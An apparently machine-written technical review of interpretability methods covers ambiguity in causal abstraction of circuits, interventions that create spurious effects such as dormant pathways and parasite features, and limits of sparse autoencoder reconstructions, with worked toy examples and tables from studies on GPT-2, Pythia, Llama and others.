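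Part of this ambiguity comes from deciding which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is p + q, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "p or q" if we count anything above 0.5 as on, and "p and q" if we set the cutoff at 1.5. Either reading is acceptable as long as we can also find consistent readings for the neurons that follow.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting from an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

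These totals overstate the number of different algorithms, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. Still, if two algorithms with different steps both pass the test, passing it does not identify the mechanism. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them down to one either. Méloux and colleagues suggest that it might help to apply causal abstraction more strictly, which would require accounting for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out.

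They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions, and an engineer who only wants to predict or control a network may likewise accept two explanations. This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree on every case of interest. If they predict different results for an intervention that nobody has tried, the engineer needs to know which one is right.

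### Circuits that change with the analyst's choices

Researchers can check whether different reasonable methods find the same circuit in a language model, even though nobody can list every circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) did this for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on the indirect object task. The study combined published options for seven choices, such as how to ablate a connection and how to score a circuit, into 15,840 settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required score. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their combined connections.

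A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement like one a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The statement said where in the model the behavior mainly occurs and how widely it is spread. Two settings led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement placed the behavior in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When circuits of equal size were compared and size was left out of the statement, the figure fell to 27.1 percent. It was 38.2 percent for random circuits, so the methods find something real, but the result still depends heavily on the settings the analyst chooses.

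Different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. Although the circuits looked specialized for their own kind of token, connections found only with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and vice versa. A core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of their performance in all but the smallest model. Repeated runs with the same kind of token also gave different circuits. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that the researchers had trained to use two different mechanisms.

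Mahale argues that this can't explain the GPT-2 results, because the circuits there did not get the same examples right, and agreed barely more often than chance would predict from their accuracy. This low agreement is weak evidence of different mechanisms. The smallest circuits, a third of the total, were right on only about 51 percent of examples, so they hardly explain the behavior. The most accurate were right on about 95 percent, and low agreement among them only means that their few mistakes fell on different examples. The two studies are also compatible, since Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs and kept the discovery method fixed, while Mahale mostly varied the method. Mahale's study covers one model and one task.

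### Two inputs that are always equal

An explanation can also be wrong when the map is simple and every permitted test succeeds. Imagine a network with two inputs, a and b, that copies a to a middle unit, copies the middle unit to the output, and ignores b. Suppose a and b are always equal in the data, so the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Someone proposes a causal model in which b sets the middle unit, which sets the output. On both inputs, this model gives the right values for b, the middle unit and the output, and it correctly predicts what happens when we set the middle unit to 0 or 1. It is a perfect abstraction by the standard of agreement under these interventions, but it has the wrong input as the cause. On the input (1, 0), it would predict an output of 0, but the network would output 1.

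We could defend the explanation by restricting it to inputs where a and b are equal. This rules out the false prediction, but the explanation still attributes to b an effect that a causes. More tests on those inputs wouldn't help, because the two explanations make the same predictions there. In a language model, a and b might be two words that appear together in every test sentence. We would need a sentence with only one of them to find out which word the model uses.

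## Interventions that create the effect they are meant to detect

Allowing only linear maps rules out the lookup table behind the theorem on unrestricted maps, but a linear map can also mislead, because patching along a direction can create an activation that may affect the output through a route the model doesn't use in normal runs. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, interchange intervention accuracy still counts the test as a success.

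### A dormant pathway in three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show the problem in a network small enough to work through by hand. The network takes a number x, sets its three neurons (h₁, h₂, h₃) to (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron holds the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third carries the input to the output.

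Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5. Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. We could instead patch along the diagonal direction that points equally toward the first and second neurons. The two runs differ by 4 in the first neuron and by 0 in the second, and this patch splits the difference evenly, adding 2 to each. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as with the correct patch, although the third neuron hasn't changed.

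Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant. Patching along either one alone doesn't change the output. Patching along the diagonal does, because the inputs' difference along the disconnected direction also shifts the activation along the dormant direction, which affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in the task of working out whether Mary or John receives the drink. Earlier work had traced this behavior to attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which mark the name to avoid, and to later heads that use this signal. An MLP layer, which processes each token position separately, lies between the two groups of heads, and the earlier work found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction in this layer and another in the residual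 stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. Patching along either direction was supposed to make the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

| Patch | Fall in log-odds favoring the right name | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
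| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction within that activation removed almost half of the preference. Many such directions can exist because the layer's output weights reduce its 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, leaving at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect on the layer's output.

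### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such effects as facts about how a network arranges its activations, and write that well-supported examples would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

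The three-neuron network gives them some support. We can describe its first two neurons by two perpendicular diagonals, one contributing x to the output and the other −x. The third neuron contributes another x, so the network computes x − x + x. Patching the first diagonal replaces the first x, and in this description that diagonal carries the input just as the third neuron does. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their small network. But in a language model, a similar redescription would have to mix activations from separate components. They also find it implausible that MLP layers throughout a model hold two copies of a signal that exactly cancel.

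The two groups also disagree about how to detect the problem. Makelov and colleagues remove the part of a direction that later weights ignore and patch along the rest. If most of the effect disappears, they suspect a dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third neuron, which everyone agrees is faithful, and find that only 20 percent of the effect remains, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

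That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to full length, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, the output is 5 again. (According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but the calculation gives the opposite result.) But rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading diagonal, so the test still can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

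Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2 percent of switched answers as a failure to find anything, because their own study of Alpaca reached about 85 percent. They point out that log-odds can fall by half without changing the model's answer, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 50.5 to 50.25 percent. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three shifts of this size would together change the answer. Neither argument removes the contrast between 46.7 percent for the direction and −8 percent for the layer that contains it. Atticus Geiger coauthored both Wu and colleagues' reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024).

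### A gender feature that seems to control verb number

A dormant pathway requires one direction that has no effect and another that never varies, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that two directions in ordinary use can produce the same kind of error. A competent language model distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects to choose between "he" and "she", and singular from plural subjects to choose between "is" and "are". Gender doesn't affect the verb, since "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" both take "is". Yet a linear map can make the model appear to follow the rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

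Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is gender, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The second is number, and the model outputs "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so "man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1). Copying only the gender coordinate from "woman" to "man" gives (1, −1), and the verb is still "is". But a linear map can define a variable whose value is the gender coordinate and whose edits move both coordinates equally. The two gender values differ by 2, so patching this variable from "woman" to "man" adds 2 to both coordinates, which gives (1, 1) and changes the verb to "are".

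For any linear map and a single patched variable,

new activation = base + [r · (source − base)] w

where r is the direction that determines the size of the edit and w is the direction in which the activation moves. In a rotation, r and w are the same. At most half of a difference along one direction can then become movement along a perpendicular one, so in the example a rotation would only reach (0, 0), the boundary between the two verbs. Other invertible linear maps only need r · w = 1, which lets w include as much of the second direction as the edit requires.

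Sutter and colleagues call a direction that separates two kinds of input discriminative, and one that pushes the output toward a certain behavior a steering direction. A parasite feature is a variable that joins the two when they operate independently in the model. The paper proves that a linear map can join them under three conditions:

1. Moving far enough along the steering direction always produces one behavior, and moving far enough the other way always produces the alternative.
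2. The discriminative direction separates the two kinds of input, with a clear gap between them.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and inputs of the same kind lie close together along the discriminative direction. The map must amplify the difference between the two kinds until it pushes any activation past the steering threshold. It amplifies differences within each kind too, and those must stay too small to change the output.

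None of these conditions requires the input property to influence the behavior. The proof also assumes that the network's ordinary outputs fit the algorithm, because patching an input into itself changes nothing. A second theorem covers rotations but requires a wider gap between the two kinds of input, because a rotation can't amplify the difference.

### Verb agreement in Pythia and carrying in Llama

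To test whether such features occur in practice, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activations and then applies a linear map to just two of the new coordinates.

In Pythia-1B, the maps were trained on 400 pairs of sentences with singular subjects. On new sentences, patching the supposed gender variable strongly shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs, more than rotations alone did. In Qwen2-1.5B, the odds changed about 17-fold in the best layer, compared with about 8-fold for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map changed the odds roughly 12-fold, so restricting researchers to rotations may not prevent the problem. Since these models don't normally give women plural verbs, the results show control over the odds, not an exact match with the false rule.

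The researchers then moved test sentences to points across the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the verb changed. The sentences separated by gender along one diagonal, but the verb changed along the perpendicular one. When they repeated this for genuine number agreement, singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs.

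Unlike the gender rule, the hypothesis in the second experiment was a serious proposal about language models. Researchers had suggested in an interpretability benchmark that a model adding two-digit numbers stores whether to carry a one. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the model does store this, patching the carry variable from the second sum into the first should give 81. Rotations could not find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible maps appeared to find it, most clearly in layer 20. The plane again had perpendicular diagonals, one separating sums with and without a carry and the other changing the answer by 10.

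Sutter and colleagues then removed both coordinates from the model's activations in that layer. Accuracy on addition was 98.8 percent, compared with 99.1 percent for the intact model and an average of 99.12 percent after removing random planes of the same size. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 need a carry, so accuracy should have fallen much further if the model depended on this plane to carry.

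The paper calls this strong evidence, but not proof, that the feature is parasitic, because the model might normally use the plane and compensate when it is removed. A further experiment makes the high patching score less impressive. The same distinction between sums with and without a carry could be made to change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 percent accuracy, although a carry should only change it by 10.

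The diagnosis is less certain for carrying than for gender. The paper doesn't formally define when two directions operate independently. For gender and verb number, we can use English grammar to judge this. But a carry should change the answer by 10, so only the geometry and the ablation suggest that this link is false. Llama may still have a carry variable elsewhere, or one that it encodes nonlinearly.

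### Activations that the model never produces

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies the broader problem that patching often produces activations unlike any the model computes by itself. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its center. With enough patches, this happens for almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured shifts away from natural activations for three common methods applied to language models, including a version of distributed alignment search.

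A shift is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. For example, a later layer might respond only to whether a variable is positive or negative, so an unusual size makes no difference. A shift is harmful, or "pernicious" in the paper's terms, if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behavior in an untested context.

In one example, a network assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit but never the third. Adding the average difference between the two classes' activations to the two class B examples makes the network classify both as class A, but one only because the third unit becomes active. Replacing that example's edited activation with the nearest blend of natural class A activations turns the third unit off, and the network no longer classifies the example as class A.

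The effect of the same edit can also depend on other inputs. In an extended version of the network, setting a separate context value to 0.8 doesn't change how the natural examples are classified, but it switches the edited example from class A to a third class. Testing the edit without that context would miss the change.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim being made. In the three-neuron network, the patched activation (3, 2, 1) gives the same output as the natural activation (5, 0, 5). The difference between them matters to a claim about which neuron carries the input, but not to a claim about what the output will be.

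The paper proposes reducing the problem by training alignment maps with a penalty for the distance between an edited activation and the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a small artificial task, a modified version also helped the maps work on classes left out of training. However, smaller shifts don't guarantee that an edit avoids hidden pathways, and the paper offers no general way to identify the harmful ones.

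### Learned edits with more effect than the whole activation

Patching a learned direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation, although we might expect it to have at most the same effect if the direction carries a signal. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared the two in six language models with up to 1 billion parameters. They learned the directions using distributed alignment search with its usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer. Patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites they tested, where a site is one part of the sentence at one layer.

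For small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching everything only if patching the rest has the opposite effect. Suppose the source and base activations differ by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Patching everything changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.207, because the edit also moves the second coordinate, which is the same in both runs. Patching the perpendicular direction changes the output by −0.207. In the dormant pathway case, the output depends only on the second coordinate. Patching everything then has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) changes the output by 0.5.

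In one of the paper's examples, a movie review ends "I cherished it". At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole activation produces 9 percent of the effect of replacing the entire input, but patching the learned direction produces 86 percent. Most of the extra effect arises because the edit makes later attention heads attend more to that word. Across all sites, holding attention fixed removed 58 percent of the excess, while whole-activation patches kept 90 percent of their effect.

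At 4,300 sites, the learned edit changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. The edit's effect at these sites was usually small, with a median of 4 percent of the effect of replacing the input.

Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by changing the training objective so that the edit was trained to match the effect of patching the whole activation. The network limits how large the edit's effect can be, but the objective largely determines how large it is within that limit. A larger score alone is therefore not evidence that a method has found the variable more precisely.

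Testing on new inputs doesn't always expose the excess, because it can persist on them. In all 13 two-name cases with unfamiliar sentence templates for the Mary and John task, edits just before the output still had a larger effect than replacing the entire input. In other tasks, the excess often disappeared when the sentence construction changed.

### Which checks catch which errors

Ablation tests whether the model needs what the map has found, which is how it cast doubt on the carry variable. It can't test the gender rule, because the model doesn't normally follow that rule. It can also give a misleading result if it removes only the learned direction. In the three-neuron network, removing the misleading diagonal changes (x, 0, x) to (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output falls to 0 and the diagonal looks essential. Removing the first two neurons leaves the output at x, so the network doesn't need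 them. Sutter and colleagues' ablation was informative partly because it removed the whole plane.

Patching the whole activation can reveal inflated effects, as well as apparent signals at sites that pass nothing on, such as the MLP layer in GPT-2. It should also reveal the gender rule, since replacing everything the model computed for "man" with what it computed for "woman" should leave the verb as "is". But it does not reveal the error in the three-neuron network, where patching all three neurons and patching the diagonal both give 5. It is also a poor test of the carry variable, because copying the whole activation from 18 + 11 would tend to copy the answer 29 instead of producing 81. A direction that has more effect than the whole activation is also not necessarily false. Patching the learned direction in GPT-2's residual stream had more effect than patching the whole residual stream,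 but Makelov and colleagues had separate evidence that the model uses that direction.

Comparing patched activations with natural ones catches the dormant neuron, which is 2 after the patch and 0 in every normal run. It also flags the correct patch, (1, 0, 5), because the first and third neurons are always equal in normal runs. Researchers therefore still have to check whether a flagged difference affects the output. The result also depends on which natural activations are used. After the gender patch, the activation (1, 1) may look ordinary because a plural subject such as "women" could produce it. It looks unusual only when compared with activations from singular feminine subjects, whose number coordinate is −1.

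## What sparse autoencoders lose between activations and behavior

The methods described so far start with a hypothesized algorithm and search for its variables in a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features from the activations without such a hypothesis, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature stands for. But the features usually rebuild the activations only approximately, and what they miss may affect the model's behavior.

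### The encoder, the code and the decoder

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents many more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few features at a time. An SAE tries to recover those directions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design. For an activation x, the encoder computes a code

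f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

where W₁ and b₁ are learned weights and σ turns negative values into zero. Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and most of them are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

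The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ. Raising λ gives a sparser code and a larger error. Some SAEs penalize the number of active features instead, and TopK SAEs keep only the k strongest. A related network, the transcoder, is trained to predict a component's output from its input. He and colleagues trained SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, they used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, with a target of 80 or 160 active features per token.

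### Two scores for a reconstruction

The first common score is unexplained variance, the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an SAE that does no better than always outputting the average activation.

For the second score, researchers replace x with x̂, run the rest of the model, and record how much the next-token loss rises. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the token that actually comes next. If the replacement halves that probability, the loss rises by 1 bit, or 0.69 nats with natural logarithms.

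Unexplained variance measures only the error in the reconstructed activation, while the change in loss also depends on how later layers process that error. He et al. found that allowing more active features hardly affected unexplained variance but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. In the smallest model, replacing activations with their reconstructions did much more damage in layers 2 to 4 than in the first two layers, even though the SAEs explained a substantial share of the variance throughout the network.

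### Adding the reconstruction error back

Adding the reconstruction error e = x − x̂ back to an SAE's output x̂ recovers the original activation x, so the model behaves exactly as it did before. This is true of any SAE, even one that always outputs zero, in which case e is the whole activation. Exact recovery is therefore not evidence that the features are right.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tests features by removing them from the original activation and leaving the reconstruction error in place, so any change in the output comes from the removed features and not from a poor reconstruction. However, the error still influences the output without appearing in the explanation. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work by Engels and colleagues as evidence that this error can carry structure and affect behavior.

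Suppose an activation is (10, 1), and the model writes "are" if the second coordinate is above 0.5 and "is" otherwise. An SAE reconstructs the activation as (10, 0), so the error is (0, 1). With the error added back, the model correctly writes "are", but none of the SAE's features explains why. If the error is left out, the model writes "is".

### Equal errors with unequal effects

Another SAE might rebuild the same activation as (9, 1). The squared error is 1 in both cases. If each coordinate is a feature, the feature strengths also sum to 10 in both, so the two reconstructions have the same training loss. Yet (10, 0) changes the verb because it loses the small value entirely, while (9, 1) preserves the verb and gets the large value wrong by only 10 percent.

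Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this for linear readouts, which are probes that predict a target from a weighted sum of the coordinates. There are always two reconstructions with equal squared error, equally sparse codes and equal average damage to readouts, each of which preserves some readout better than the other does. In the paper's example, two activations lie along different axes, and each reconstruction gets the length of a different one wrong by 0.5. Both reconstructions have a squared error of 0.25 and one active feature per activation, but they damage different readouts.

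The proof compares a probe fitted to the original activations with one refitted to the reconstructions. The model's later layers can't be refitted this way because their weights are fixed. If a reconstruction swapped the coordinates, turning (10, 1) into (1, 10), a refitted probe would perform just as well, but the next layer would receive 10 where it normally receives 1.

Deshpande also trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with an added penalty for damage to readouts. These SAEs did 10.6 to 11.4 percent less damage than ordinary SAEs, with almost the same reconstruction error and sparsity. When they were substituted into the model, its predictions on web text stayed slightly closer to the original ones. But on the task of identifying whether Mary or John receives the drink, the model's accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary SAEs. So when two SAEs have nearly the same reconstruction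 error and sparsity, which one gives better results in the model can depend on the text.

### A dominant direction that hides error

In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first one in the text. These massive activations draw attention to those tokens, and they can put most of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how this distorts the variance score. If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, then

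total unexplained = w × (unexplained along that direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained on the rest)

Training strongly pushes an SAE to rebuild the dominant direction well, because errors there add so much to the loss. If that direction holds 90 percent of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, nearly all the unexplained variance is in the other directions. A reported 5 percent of unexplained variance then means that about 5/0.1 = 50 percent of the variance in those directions is unexplained.

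Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with 64 active features on the middle layers of nine models. They measured both figures, as well as the rise in loss when they replaced the activation with its reconstruction.

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Total unexplained | Unexplained on the rest | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
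| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.03% | 14.9% | 0.159 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The SAE for Qwen leaves about 1/180 as much of the total variance unexplained as the one for Gemma-2-9B. But it leaves more of the remaining variance unexplained, and substituting its reconstructions for the model's activations raises the loss more. The unexplained share of the remaining variance doesn't reliably predict the rise in loss either, since Pythia-70M has the smallest share and the second-largest rise. Models may differ in how sensitive they are to the same error, so comparisons between them are only a rough guide.

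The size of this problem in published SAEs depends on how their developers prepared the activations. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the error on the rest is typically 2 to 5 percent larger than the total error. For Qwen Scope it is typically about 99 times larger, but only about 3 percent larger when the most extreme activations are left out, as they were in training.

### Important features that change from run to run

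The dominant direction also distorts the ranking of features. Researchers often measure a feature's importance by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and recording the rise in loss. In five of the models with a strongly dominant direction, Delisle and Tan found that most of the top-ranked features did not reappear after retraining the SAE from a different random start, although we would expect important features to do so. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

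For example, to rebuild (10, 0), where the first coordinate is the dominant direction, an SAE could use one feature along (1, 0) with a strength of 10, or two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) with a strength of 6.25 each. The two features also give (10, 0) because their second coordinates cancel. A TopK SAE limits the number of active features but not their strength, so if the limit leaves room for a second feature, its training objective doesn't favor the first solution. Another training run may learn a different pair.

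Setting one feature of the pair to zero leaves (5, −3.75). The second coordinate was 0 in the original activation, so the ablation creates a signal the model never computed. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lies outside the dominant direction, which reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average damage. The importance score therefore mostly measured how the SAE's own features cancel.

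Penalizing feature strength favors the single feature, which gets a lower penalty, 10 against 12.5 for the pair. In GPT-2, adding this penalty raised the share of top features with a match from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of matching top features from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. It helped much less with the error on the rest, which fell by about a third in Qwen but by less than 5 percent in the other eight models.

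### Predicting joint effects from single features

An explanation usually involves several features, so researchers need to know whether their separate effects add up. The decoder adds features together, but later layers can combine them nonlinearly. Suppose two features each contribute 1 to a later neuron that outputs their sum minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. The output is 1 with both features present and 0 if either or both are removed. The separate effects add up to a fall of 2, but removing both features lowers the output by only 1.

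Ma and colleagues tested this in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviors, such as verb agreement and recalling facts. For each prompt, they took the 16 strongest features, removed random subsets of them, and measured the behavior, for example by how strongly the language model preferred the right verb. They used 256 subsets to fit a model in which each feature has a fixed effect, then tested it on 128 others.

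At the main layer chosen in each model, simple addition worked well, with the median share of unpredicted variation ranging from 1.5 to 8.2 percent across the 18 combinations of model and behavior. Including a term for each pair of features improved the ranking of subsets in all 18. The learned features also interacted less than randomly rotated versions of the same 16 contributions. For verb agreement in Mistral, the unpredicted share was 2.2 percent for the SAE's features and 12 percent for the rotated ones.

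Addition was less reliable in early layers. For the three behaviors that Ma and colleagues followed through the network, it missed 11 to 28 percent of the variation at the earliest layer tested. It missed less at the last layer in eight of nine cases. Rotated features showed a similar decline, so part of the improvement comes from having fewer layers left to run rather than from better features.

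Adding up separate effects worked worst for steering, in which researchers add feature directions to change what a model does. Ma and colleagues took 16 published directions that raise Llama's score on a multiple-choice exam, each applied at a different layer, and tested 1,024 combinations. Testing the directions one at a time was a poor guide to using them together. The sum of their separate effects left 64 percent of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and a model that also included interactions between pairs still left 39 percent unexplained.

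Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction quality, measured by unexplained variance, had almost no correlation with how often the additive model got the direction of an effect wrong. The experiments varied only 16 features and kept the other features and the reconstruction error fixed, so a good result supports claims about combinations of those 16 features, not about the whole reconstruction.

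### Trained features and random baselines

A high score would not show that training had found the model's own features if an SAE with random features scored as well as a trained one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether SAEs that score well recover the true features, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

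They then trained SAEs on real language models while holding part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones on all four standard measures:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts in single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
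| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This is strong evidence against relying on the measures, but weaker evidence that training finds nothing, because every baseline still learned some of its weights. In one version, each feature direction could move until its cosine similarity with its random starting direction fell to 0.8. At that limit, it could have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting direction, while two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity near zero.

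Other comparisons favor trained features. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced a trained encoder with a random one of the same width and similar average sparsity. The trained encoder found matching items better in 16 of 17 tests. Some of the gap may be because the random codes were less evenly sparse and 11 percent of their features were never active in a calibration sample.

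A random baseline is also easy to beat. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports steering tests in which all 15 SAEs beat a random direction of the same size. Only two beat the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs, which can be computed without an SAE. Results varied by up to 18.4 percentage points between SAEs that differed only in their random initialization, so a result from one SAE may not hold for another.

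### A certificate for the substitute model

Most of these scores are averages over a test sample. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) instead uses the SAE to calculate a certificate, an upper limit on the original model's loss on all text of the same kind. The paper uses the term "proxy" for the model with the activation at one layer replaced by a reconstruction, which uses the 64 strongest features for each activation.

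They first run the SAE on a separate calibration text and collect every feature that appears among the strongest 64. A restricted proxy may use only features from this pool. The certificate has three main terms:

original model's loss ≤ restricted proxy's loss + reconstruction gap + Δ × missing-feature rate

The reconstruction gap is the average absolute difference between the original model's loss and the unrestricted proxy's loss. The missing-feature rate is the share of new inputs that need a feature outside the pool. Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses, which is finite because the method averages every prediction equally with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

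The inequality follows from two bounds. First, the original model's loss exceeds the unrestricted proxy's by at most the reconstruction gap, on average. Second, the two proxies are identical unless a feature is missing, in which case their losses differ by at most Δ. The full certificate adds margins for sampling error, which shrink as the test sample grows.

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 16.97 × 0.0029 = 0.05 bits, which total about 7.17 bits. With the sampling margins for 10,000 test sequences, the limit is 7.92 bits. The model's actual loss is about 5.3 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits for Llama. With 2,000 to 5,000 test sequences, the certificate met this standard in all three models tested.

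| Model | Measured loss (bits) | Certified limit | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.19 | 9.18 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.94 | 8.34 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5.30 | 8.24 | 16.97 |

A stricter version, which holds for every possible pool of the same size, gave limits of 13.96, 16.91 and 16.46 bits. These are also below the value for a uniform guess, though only slightly for Llama.

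The calibration text must be long enough to cover the features needed for new inputs. For Llama, lengthening it from 0.28 million to 2.24 million tokens cut the missing-feature rate from 24.7 to 0.3 percent and lowered the limit from 12.05 to 7.92 bits.

The result also depends heavily on which layer of Llama is used. The table below gives, for each layer, the lowest limit possible with unlimited test data and how often the proxy and the original model rank the same token first.

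| Layer | Restricted proxy's loss (bits) | Reconstruction gap | Lowest possible limit | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 25.24 | 0.0% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
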